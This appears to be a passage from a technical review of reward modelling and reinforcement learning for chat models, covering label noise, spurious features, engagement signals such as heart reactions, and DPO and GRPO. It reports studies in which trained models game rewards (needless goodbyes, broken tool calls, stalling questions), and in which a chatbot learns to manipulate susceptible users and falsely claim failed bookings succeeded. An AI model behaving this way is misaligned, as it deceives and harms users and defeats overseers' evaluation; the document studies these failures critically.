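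For training, single labels worked as well as unanimous ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, so they shrink the fitted differences in score but mostly don't change the order. This suggests paying for one label per training pair and three per test pair. The experiment probably understates the case for single labels, because its random-label set used the same pool of pairs, while the money spent on judging each pair three times would have bought single judgements of three times as many pairs. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement than engagement, which is a matter of taste.

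Adding annotators can't correct a bias they all share. If three annotators all like emoji, they will choose the reply with more emoji, and the reward model will learn to give such replies higher scores.

### Length, formatting and stock phrases

A feature is spurious when it raises the reward model's score without making the response better. Length is the best-known example, but almost any surface habit can become spurious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score responses containing apologies highly. Meta's list of overused phrases included "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", at 3 to 4 per cent each.

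Meta discards pairs that differ greatly in length or emoji, which deals with the features it already suspects. To look for others, it defines features that a program can compute from a response and its conversation. Some are yes-or-no, such as whether the response contains "I feel like", and others are counts. Meta compares how common each feature is in chosen and rejected responses, and does the same for the responses that its reward model accepts for fine-tuning and those that it rejects. It also measures the features in the chat model's output after each stage of training, to find which stage caused a change.

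Suppose an audit of 10,000 pairs finds "I feel like" in 1,200 chosen responses and 800 rejected ones. In 200 pairs the phrase occurs in both responses, so those pairs can't be used to compare responses with and without it. That leaves 1,000 pairs in which only the chosen response has the phrase and 600 in which only the rejected one does, so the response with the phrase wins 62.5 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as for length, this is an advantage of $\ln(1000/600) \approx 0.51$ points.

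This result does not prove that the phrase is spurious. People may like the phrase itself, or it may just be common in warm replies, which they like for other reasons. To find out, the company can add the phrase to some responses, delete it from others and change nothing else. If the versions with the phrase score half a point higher but people choose each version about equally often, the reward model overvalues the phrase. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) make similar systematic changes to the inputs of reward models. They suspect that recent reward models' improvement on standard tests is partly due to overfitting.

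Auditing the reward model can still fail to show why a chat model develops a habit. In one experiment, Meta removed all emoji from the reward model's input before scoring, so emoji could not affect the score directly. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns and amplifying it. That is plausible, but replies with emoji may also be worded more excitedly, and the reward model could have favoured that wording. Meta now also uses a program to remove stock phrases and repair formatting in the fine-tuning data and training prompts, which helped cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60 per cent.

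Generative reward models, which are language models that write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one, make some spurious features easier to see. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is comforting and ends in a bulleted list, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The reward model correctly picks the comforting reply, but because bullet points are easier to scan. An accuracy test counts this as a success, yet a chat model trained against such a reward model may learn to add bullet points instead of comforting the user.

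### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Public benchmarks are a quick way to compare reward models. RewardBench 2, for example, has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. Whether a good result is informative depends on how the company plans to use the scores.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts well how it will perform in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a chat model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the same chat model, on tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the choices. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a similar link on a smaller scale. A fitting method that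 improved a reward model's accuracy on pairs also led it to pick the best of four responses about two percentage points more often.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better chat model. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a chat model that began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped. These had been built on a different version of Llama from the chat model, although both versions came from the same original. Results also fell sharply when the reward model had been fitted to different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own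 chat model and data instead of downloading that reward model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an equally weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the true gain from training with it. They trained four small chat models with each of 13 reward models and measured that gain with a gold reward model. When accuracy was measured on the training prompts, its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain even less well.

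Part of their explanation is that accuracy counts all misrankings equally, though some affect training more than others. Suppose the chat model's responses to a prompt average 2.0 points. If two poor replies score 0.5 and 0.9 in the wrong order, the error does little harm, because training makes both rarer. If a poor reply scores 3.5, training makes it more common. Some errors help. When a mediocre reply such as "That sounds tough" is very common, training can settle on it and take a long time to find anything better, and scoring it too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues prove these effects for a simplified chat model with a single prompt. They propose a measure that ignores misrankings in which the wrongly favoured response still scores below the chat model's average. This measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but it never predicted the gain well.

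The spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tests a reward model made by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their ranking. It was perfectly accurate, yet the chat model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on the chat model's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including artificial ones with perfect accuracy, so the exact values mean little. They also describe early progress, and over longer training, inaccurate reward models were more likely to stop helping or do harm.

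Lai and colleagues argue that whether a reward model can be trusted depends on the soundness of its reasons as well as its accuracy. They compared two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The chat model's reward rose steadily during training with both, but its performance on independent tests improved with one and collapsed with the other. On one benchmark, the reward model that led to the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other. Across all the reward models they tried, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chat model's later performance. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when they counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound.

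Those figures are probably too good to generalise. They come from a few judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give sound reasons. The language model Gemini 3 Pro was used both to prepare the reference reasons and to check whether the judges' reasons matched them. The method also can't be applied directly to a reward model like Meta's, which produces a score and no explanation, so the feature audit is the nearest substitute.

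The surest test of a reward model is to train a chat model with it and evaluate the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use. A company that is training a chat model anyway can check the reward model during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for questions with known answers, comparing the reward with whether the response was correct for all 25,600 responses that a chat model produced during training. The reward, an estimated probability that the answer was correct, differed from the actual success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the chat model's true accuracy.

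Open-ended chat has no correct answers to check scores against, but people can judge a few hundred pairs of responses from versions of the chat model saved during training. When two responses' scores differ by one point, people should choose the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time. If that figure falls to 55 per cent in later versions, the reward model is giving different scores to responses that people find about equally good. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends tracking responses with unusually high scores but little independent support, because these are the most likely to exploit an error in the reward model.

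## Using reactions and other user behaviour as reward

Users of a released chat model also judge its replies, mostly without being asked. They tap a heart, press thumbs down, ask for a different reply or stop writing. A company can train another kind of reward model, called a user-signal model, on this behaviour to predict how a user will act after a given response.

The main argument for using behaviour as reward is that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, so their choices may not reflect what users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes training models for Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Behaviour is also plentiful. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters, reported serving over 70 million responses a day. Users retried about 20 per cent of them (14 million), edited 3 per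 cent (2.1 million) and rated 1 per cent (700,000). The difficulty is that people tap reactions, retry and leave for many reasons besides the quality of the last reply.

### Turning behaviour into labels

A user normally sees only one response, whereas an annotator compares two responses to the same conversation, so each training example is a conversation $x$, a response $y$ and a label $s$, which is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. Meta tried five labels for its social characters: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with a heart, gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down or sent written feedback. Nie and colleagues trained a separate classifier for most of these, usually starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each classifier gives a response a score $u(x,y)$, and $\sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability of the behaviour. The loss has the same form as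 the pairwise preference model's, with $s$ as the label.

It helps to split the score into two parts,

$$u(x,y) = a(x) + b(x,y),$$

where $a$ is how readily users react in this sort of conversation and $b$ is what the particular response adds. In the Bradley–Terry model $a$ cancels, because both responses belong to the same conversation. Here it stays, and learning $a$ may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. Suppose users heart one reply in 200 during romantic roleplay and one in 5,000 when asking about tax. A classifier that only recognises the topic will predict hearts fairly well, yet it can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

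Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by training on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A classifier trained on these responses was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with over 100,000 examples. But this test was easier than the real task, because the random choice made half the labels positive for any kind of prompt, which left no $a(x)$ for the classifier to learn.

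### Choosing which behaviour to predict

Chai ran an early experiment on which user behaviour a reward model should predict. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a 6-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on novels. A small reward model chose each of its replies by best-of-four sampling. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without retrying it, and a third whether both would happen. Separate groups of new users used the chat model with one of these reward models, or without any, for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

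| Behaviour predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the other two probably did improve retention more, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Chai normally ran the slow retention test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. If it had applied that rule here, with the model that lengthened conversations most as the previous best, it would have rejected the two that improved retention more. A likely reason for the mismatch between conversation length and retention is that people also keep writing when they want to correct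 a confusing or wrong reply.

To choose a signal, Meta first looked at how reactions related to retention. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone in a good mood may be more likely both to tap a heart and to come back.

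### Training against predicted Love reactions

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a random sample of a million would contain only about 1,000 positive examples. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10 per cent, giving 100,000 positives in a million examples, and trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on them. Raising the share multiplied the odds of a heart in the data by about 111, so the classifier's raw predictions are much higher than the live rate, averaging 2.2 per cent for the baseline chat model. This inflation has little effect on rankings, because it raises all the scores by roughly the same amount.

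On conversations from after the training period, the classifier scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not in about 85 per cent of random pairings. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since the two replies usually come from different conversations. The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

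Han and colleagues then tested whether the predicted Love rate could forecast the effect of a release. Ten earlier chat models answered the same 10,000 prompts, and they compared each model's average predicted rate with the change in its live Love rate during an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, and although ten models is a small sample, even the low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval (about 0.80 to 0.99) is a strong correlation. They conclude that Meta can use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to stop releases that would reduce Love reactions.

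However, Meta had not directly optimised any of those ten models for Love reactions. Suppose the classifier scores any reply containing "sending love" far too highly. If ordinary models use the phrase once or twice in a thousand replies, the error hardly affects their average scores, and the correlation with live reactions stays high. A model trained to raise the classifier's score might use the phrase in half its replies, and its average score would rise much more than its reactions. The 0.95 correlation is therefore good evidence for using the score to check a model trained on something else, but weak evidence about a model trained to raise the score.

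Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model. Training repeatedly sampled four responses, updated the chat model towards the best and penalised KL divergence from the starting model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

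| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on predicted Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in predicted Love rate | – | 18% | 33% |
| Rise in live Love rate | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Both times, the live gain was smaller than predicted, as expected under overoptimisation, but the shortfall could be due to chance. A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95 per cent intervals for the live gains are wide, at about 1 to 19 per cent and 19 to 37 per cent, and both predictions fall within them. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some users will have reacted several times.

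The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When users typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version, but both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The training data caused the goodbyes. People often heart the last message of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

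Much of what Han and colleagues call reward hacking looks like the result of a wrong target rather than a faulty prediction. The classifier predicted that warmer, more final replies would earn more hearts, and they did. An A/B test that counted only hearts would have favoured the version with the most needless farewells. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, but report no retention results for the three versions. Even if that link were causal, the gain would be tiny. If the earlier analysis counted hearts per message, an increase from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent.

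Han and colleagues report a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness, but the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so the loss is easier to judge as a probability. By the helpfulness reward model's scores, a typical baseline reply has about a 56 per cent chance of beating one from the aggressive version, which scores 0.25 points lower, and a 52 per cent chance of beating one from the moderate version. Han and colleagues suggest, but had not tried, rewarding predicted Love only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. This should permit a goodbye at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

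### When and why people react

Meta's work on social characters turned up similar problems. Nie and colleagues list four biases in user-signal models:

- Users often give no reaction to an early clarifying question but put a thumbs up on the final answer. The classifier then favours long answers over questions, even when the chat model needs more information.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier rewards flattery. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.
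- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies greatly between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation. The classifier can lower its loss by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- A user who is already happy with the conversation may reward whatever comes next, so the classifier gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

The last two mostly affect $a(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the conversation. They waste the classifier's capacity, but they largely cancel when it compares several responses to one prompt, and GRPO removes them by subtracting the group's average. The cancellation is incomplete because a reply can change what kind of conversation it seems to belong to. For example, a flirtatious answer to a neutral message may score well just because it looks like romance. The biases towards long answers and flattery are more dangerous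 because they are in $b(x,y)$ and so directly affect which response scores highest.

Meta therefore kept user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning. It used two of them, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs up, as extra scores in rejection sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt, picks the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes the chat model on it if the score is high enough. Picking the best of $k$ samples can make a response at most $k$ times as likely. If 0.72 per cent of replies initially contain farewells, then with eight samples at most 5.8 per cent of the selected replies can contain them, however much the classifier overrates them. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it updates the model many times in a run and each update builds on behaviour that the previous one reinforced.

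The ceiling applies to a single pass of selection. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four samples, but they did so repeatedly, and farewells still became almost four times as common. A company that ranks samples with a user-signal model in every round could get the same result more slowly.

User-signal models also add limited independent information. In a small study, the rankings of chat models by Meta's two chosen user-signal models closely matched those of its preference model, and their scores trended upwards from V7 to V12. V12 was the version that disappointed users, so the scores apparently gave little indication of the problem.

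### Learning from live conversations

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described training its coding agent, Composer, by reinforcement learning on live use. According to a summary by daily.dev, a developer news service, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and ships a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A kept edit is a better signal than a heart reaction, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found some use for it.

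Composer still learned to avoid bad rewards by emitting broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Meta's data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, because they received no thumbs. The direction of the bias depends on what the company counts as a failure. Penalising only bad edits encourages a model to ask questions instead of acting, whereas rewarding pleasing final answers encourages it to proceed without clarification. Cursor trains on fresh conversations partly because it expects older ones to increase the risk of overoptimisation.

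A user's next message contains more information than a thumb. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from it without a reward model. Their method gives the chat model the conversation $x$ together with the user's later message $o$, and measures how this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the reply it is learning from:

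$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages them. A thumbs down would have applied to the whole reply, including the correct part.

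Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations from WildChat, a public collection. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmark measures, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a general chat benchmark but lost 1.2 on difficult prompts. The logged replies came from older OpenAI models, not the models in training, and no users tried the trained models. The experiment shows that users' follow-up messages contain a usable signal, but it does not show what would happen over several rounds of live deployment.

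Removing the reward model eliminates one source of error, but users can still ask for things that are bad for them. The method also assumes that the next message is a comment on the last reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses past conversations to personalise a fixed model, similarly assumes that when users give feedback, the next response is on average more satisfying to them. It allows for exceptions, since the model may misunderstand, or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task or changed their goal.

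Other researchers are looking for signals that require no extra action from the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests signals such as mouse movement on 1,336 interactions from 59 paid workers. Such signals would be less sparse than heart reactions, but the sample is too small to show what would happen if a model were trained on them.

### Manipulating the people who give feedback

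A chat model can also earn better feedback by influencing the user who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the standard demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using models that are now small and old. They trained Llama 3 8B in four settings, where users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling or theft, asked for tickets from a booking assistant whose booking tool failed, sought advice about trying something harmful, or asked political questions.

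Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, trained the chat model on those labels, and repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged a pharmacist to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output.

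At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. It learned to encourage the susceptible users and give the others sensible advice. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When the two groups began with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the rest.

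Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Harmful behaviour persisted even when up to 75 per cent of the training data came from standard safety datasets. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the problem in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and turned to a subtler deception, talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model.

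An ordinary A/B test could easily miss this too. If a new version harms 2 per cent of users in ways they like and behaves normally with everyone else, average engagement will stay level or rise slightly. To catch the harm, a company would have to read conversations from live traffic, especially highly rated replies to vulnerable people. Paid annotation carries less of this risk, because the chat model usually has no information about the person judging it. Live-chat annotation is the exception, since annotators reveal something about themselves as they talk.

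The experiment has no real users. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, people who take the harmful step have a good experience and then give higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval made models better at misleading real people about factual and coding answers.

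In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar but less uniform pattern. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Under one training method, a Qwen model won 57.5 per cent of social-media comparisons against its original version, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. A Llama model trained the same way also won more comparisons, but for that model the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. El and Zou checked one case with real people, and the gain in appeal carried over, with 520 of 925 choices favouring the trained Llama model's product descriptions.

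*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured manipulation directly on participants in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measured changes in what people believed and did, and some of their decisions had real stakes. A company could use similar measurements to compare a chat model before and after training on user signals, although the study itself did not train models on participants' feedback.

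## Updating the chat model from the reward

Once it has a reward model, Meta updates the chat model in three stages. It first fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on examples that include high-scoring replies to recent user messages, then corrects particular faults with a small set of preference pairs, and finally runs reinforcement learning against the reward model.

### Rejection sampling

The high-scoring replies come from rejection sampling. For each conversation in the recent traffic, Nie and colleagues choose the most suitable of several chat models, generate $k$ replies with it and score them. If the highest-scoring reply reaches a threshold $c$, they add it to the fine-tuning data. Otherwise they leave the conversation out.

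Suppose a user tells a character who is a retired sea captain, "I got the job!" The chosen model writes four replies. A joke about buying the crew a drink scores 2.0, a question about the job 1.0, a curt "Well done" 0.5, and a list of tips for the first day −1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the joke goes into the training set. With a threshold of 2.5, the conversation contributes nothing. Fine-tuning then adjusts the 70B model to minimise

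$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes every token of the joke more likely. The other three replies have no effect on the update, so the model learns nothing from the fact that the list was much worse than the question.

Long conversations tend to get lower scores, so a single threshold would discard more of them and leave too little roleplay in the fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues give no values for $k$ or $c$ and do not say whether the threshold varies.

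The pool of candidate models includes 405-billion-parameter versions, which Meta trains by the same process but does not serve to users. Their replies are probably better, but using them makes the $k$-fold limit on how much more common a habit can become a weaker safeguard. The limit is relative to the model that wrote the samples, which may not be the model in training. If a 405B model used proverbs in 20 per cent of its replies and the 70B model in 2 per cent, fine-tuning the 70B model on the 405B model's replies could make proverbs ten times as common, even if they had no effect on the reward.

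For each version, Meta rebuilds the rejection-sampling data from the latest traffic. It mixes in safety and tool-use examples, fixes for known failures and the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1, which helps preserve general ability. Training on chat alone can reduce that ability. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model on chat prompts only, and its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Even with the Llama data, Meta's V7 scored 50.5 per cent on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0 for the model it started from.

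### DPO as a small patch

The second stage, DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. It relies on a property of the KL-penalised objective, whose best solution $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \tau \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a constant that depends only on the conversation. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the chat model's own probabilities can take the place of the scores. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

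$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead equivalent to one point of reward requires the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected reply's to grow by a factor of about 22,000. If both replies have 50 tokens, this happens when each token of the chosen reply becomes about 10 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected reply about 10 per cent less likely. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, provided the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

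Nie and colleagues treat DPO as a "small patch for urgent safety and style fixes", using a small set of pairs on safety and image generation together with Llama 3.1's preference data. Some replies from Meta's model repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Meta excluded the token that ends a reply from the DPO loss and penalised long replies during reinforcement learning, and the rate of such loops in live traffic fell by 57.8 per cent. Nie and colleagues do not explain the exclusion, but a likely reason is that DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected reply, including the one that ends it, which could teach the model not to stop.

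DPO works better for small fixes than as the main training method because its preference pairs are fixed in advance. As the chat model changes, it begins to write replies unlike any in the pairs, and the data contains no examples that would correct them.

### Training on the model's own replies

Online training avoids this problem by using replies generated by the current model throughout training. In online DPO, the chat model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the chosen and rejected pair. The chat model learns from the pair, then writes new replies.

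Lanchantin and colleagues compared these methods using 1,000 opening messages from WildChat and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Other language models judged the results on two chat benchmarks.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

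Both online methods did far better than DPO on fixed pairs. The replies could come from a slightly older version of the model. Refreshing the generating model every 5 or 10 updates gave AlpacaEval scores of 78.7 and 81.6, but refreshing it every 100 updates made training on chat unstable.

Some of the improvement may have come from exploiting the reward model. Replies grew longer during online training, and Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the reward model favoured length. Online DPO does not protect against such exploitation. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that sampling fresh replies does not remove the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, because the reward model still labels the pairs.

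### The GRPO objective

Meta began with online DPO and later switched to a variant of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less compute-intensive form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that needs a second large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the average score of a group of replies instead.

Written for a single token $y_t$, Meta's version maximises

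$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A\big)\right] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chat model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the same model just before it began learning from the current batch of replies, and $\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the copy that generated those replies. All the probabilities are conditional on the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply.

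In the standard form, the advantage $A$ is the number of standard deviations by which a reply's score exceeds the group's average. The sea captain's four replies have an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The table shows how each method would use them.

| Reply | Score | Rejection sampling | Online DPO | GRPO advantage |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Joke | 2.0 | Kept | Chosen | 1.18 |
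| Question | 1.0 | Discarded | Unused | 0.39 |
| "Well done" | 0.5 | Discarded | Unused | 0.00 |
| List of tips | −1.5 | Discarded | Rejected | −1.57 |

GRPO applies a reply's advantage to all its tokens. If the list of tips opened with a warm "Congratulations!", training would make that word less likely too. Lanchantin and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages here would be 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2. Nie and colleagues do not say which form Meta uses.

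Clipping matters when the model makes several updates from one batch of replies. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token from the joke began with a probability of 10 per cent, its clipped term stops growing once its probability passes 12 per cent, and the token no longer contributes to the update. For a token from the list of tips, the same happens once its probability falls below 80 per cent of its starting value. The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from blocking corrections. If updates on other tokens have lowered the joke token's probability to 5 per cent, its own term still pushes that probability back up.

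The weight $w_t$ is an importance correction. Large training systems generate replies on separate processors, often with a slightly outdated copy of the model. If that copy gave a token a probability of 2 per cent and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ gives it 3 per cent, the token appears too rarely in the sample, so the correction counts it 1.5 times. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes the training system that Meta cites for this correction, caps the weight at a constant between 2 and 10.

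Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a cap is needed. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give the same token different probabilities, and a few extreme differences can dominate an update. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the paper's bound on the noise in an update was over 20 times higher with exact correction than with none. The differences were small in a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Llama 3.1 70B is also this kind of model, so the larger source of mismatch for Meta is probably that the copy generating text is out of date.

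The last term is the KL penalty. DeepSeekMath gave it a weight of 0.04 and estimated the divergence for each sampled token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} - 1.$$

This estimate has the correct average, but differentiating it gives the gradient of a different quantity. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, show that training this way penalises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. The swap matters most for behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. Suppose emoji go from appearing in one reply in a thousand to half of all replies. If using emoji is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, the swapped penalty pulls the model back less than a third as strongly as the intended one. The swapped penalty generally worked better in Zhang and Ba's experiments, but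 those used questions with checkable answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Nie and colleagues do not say which estimator Meta uses.

### Limits on one update and on a whole round

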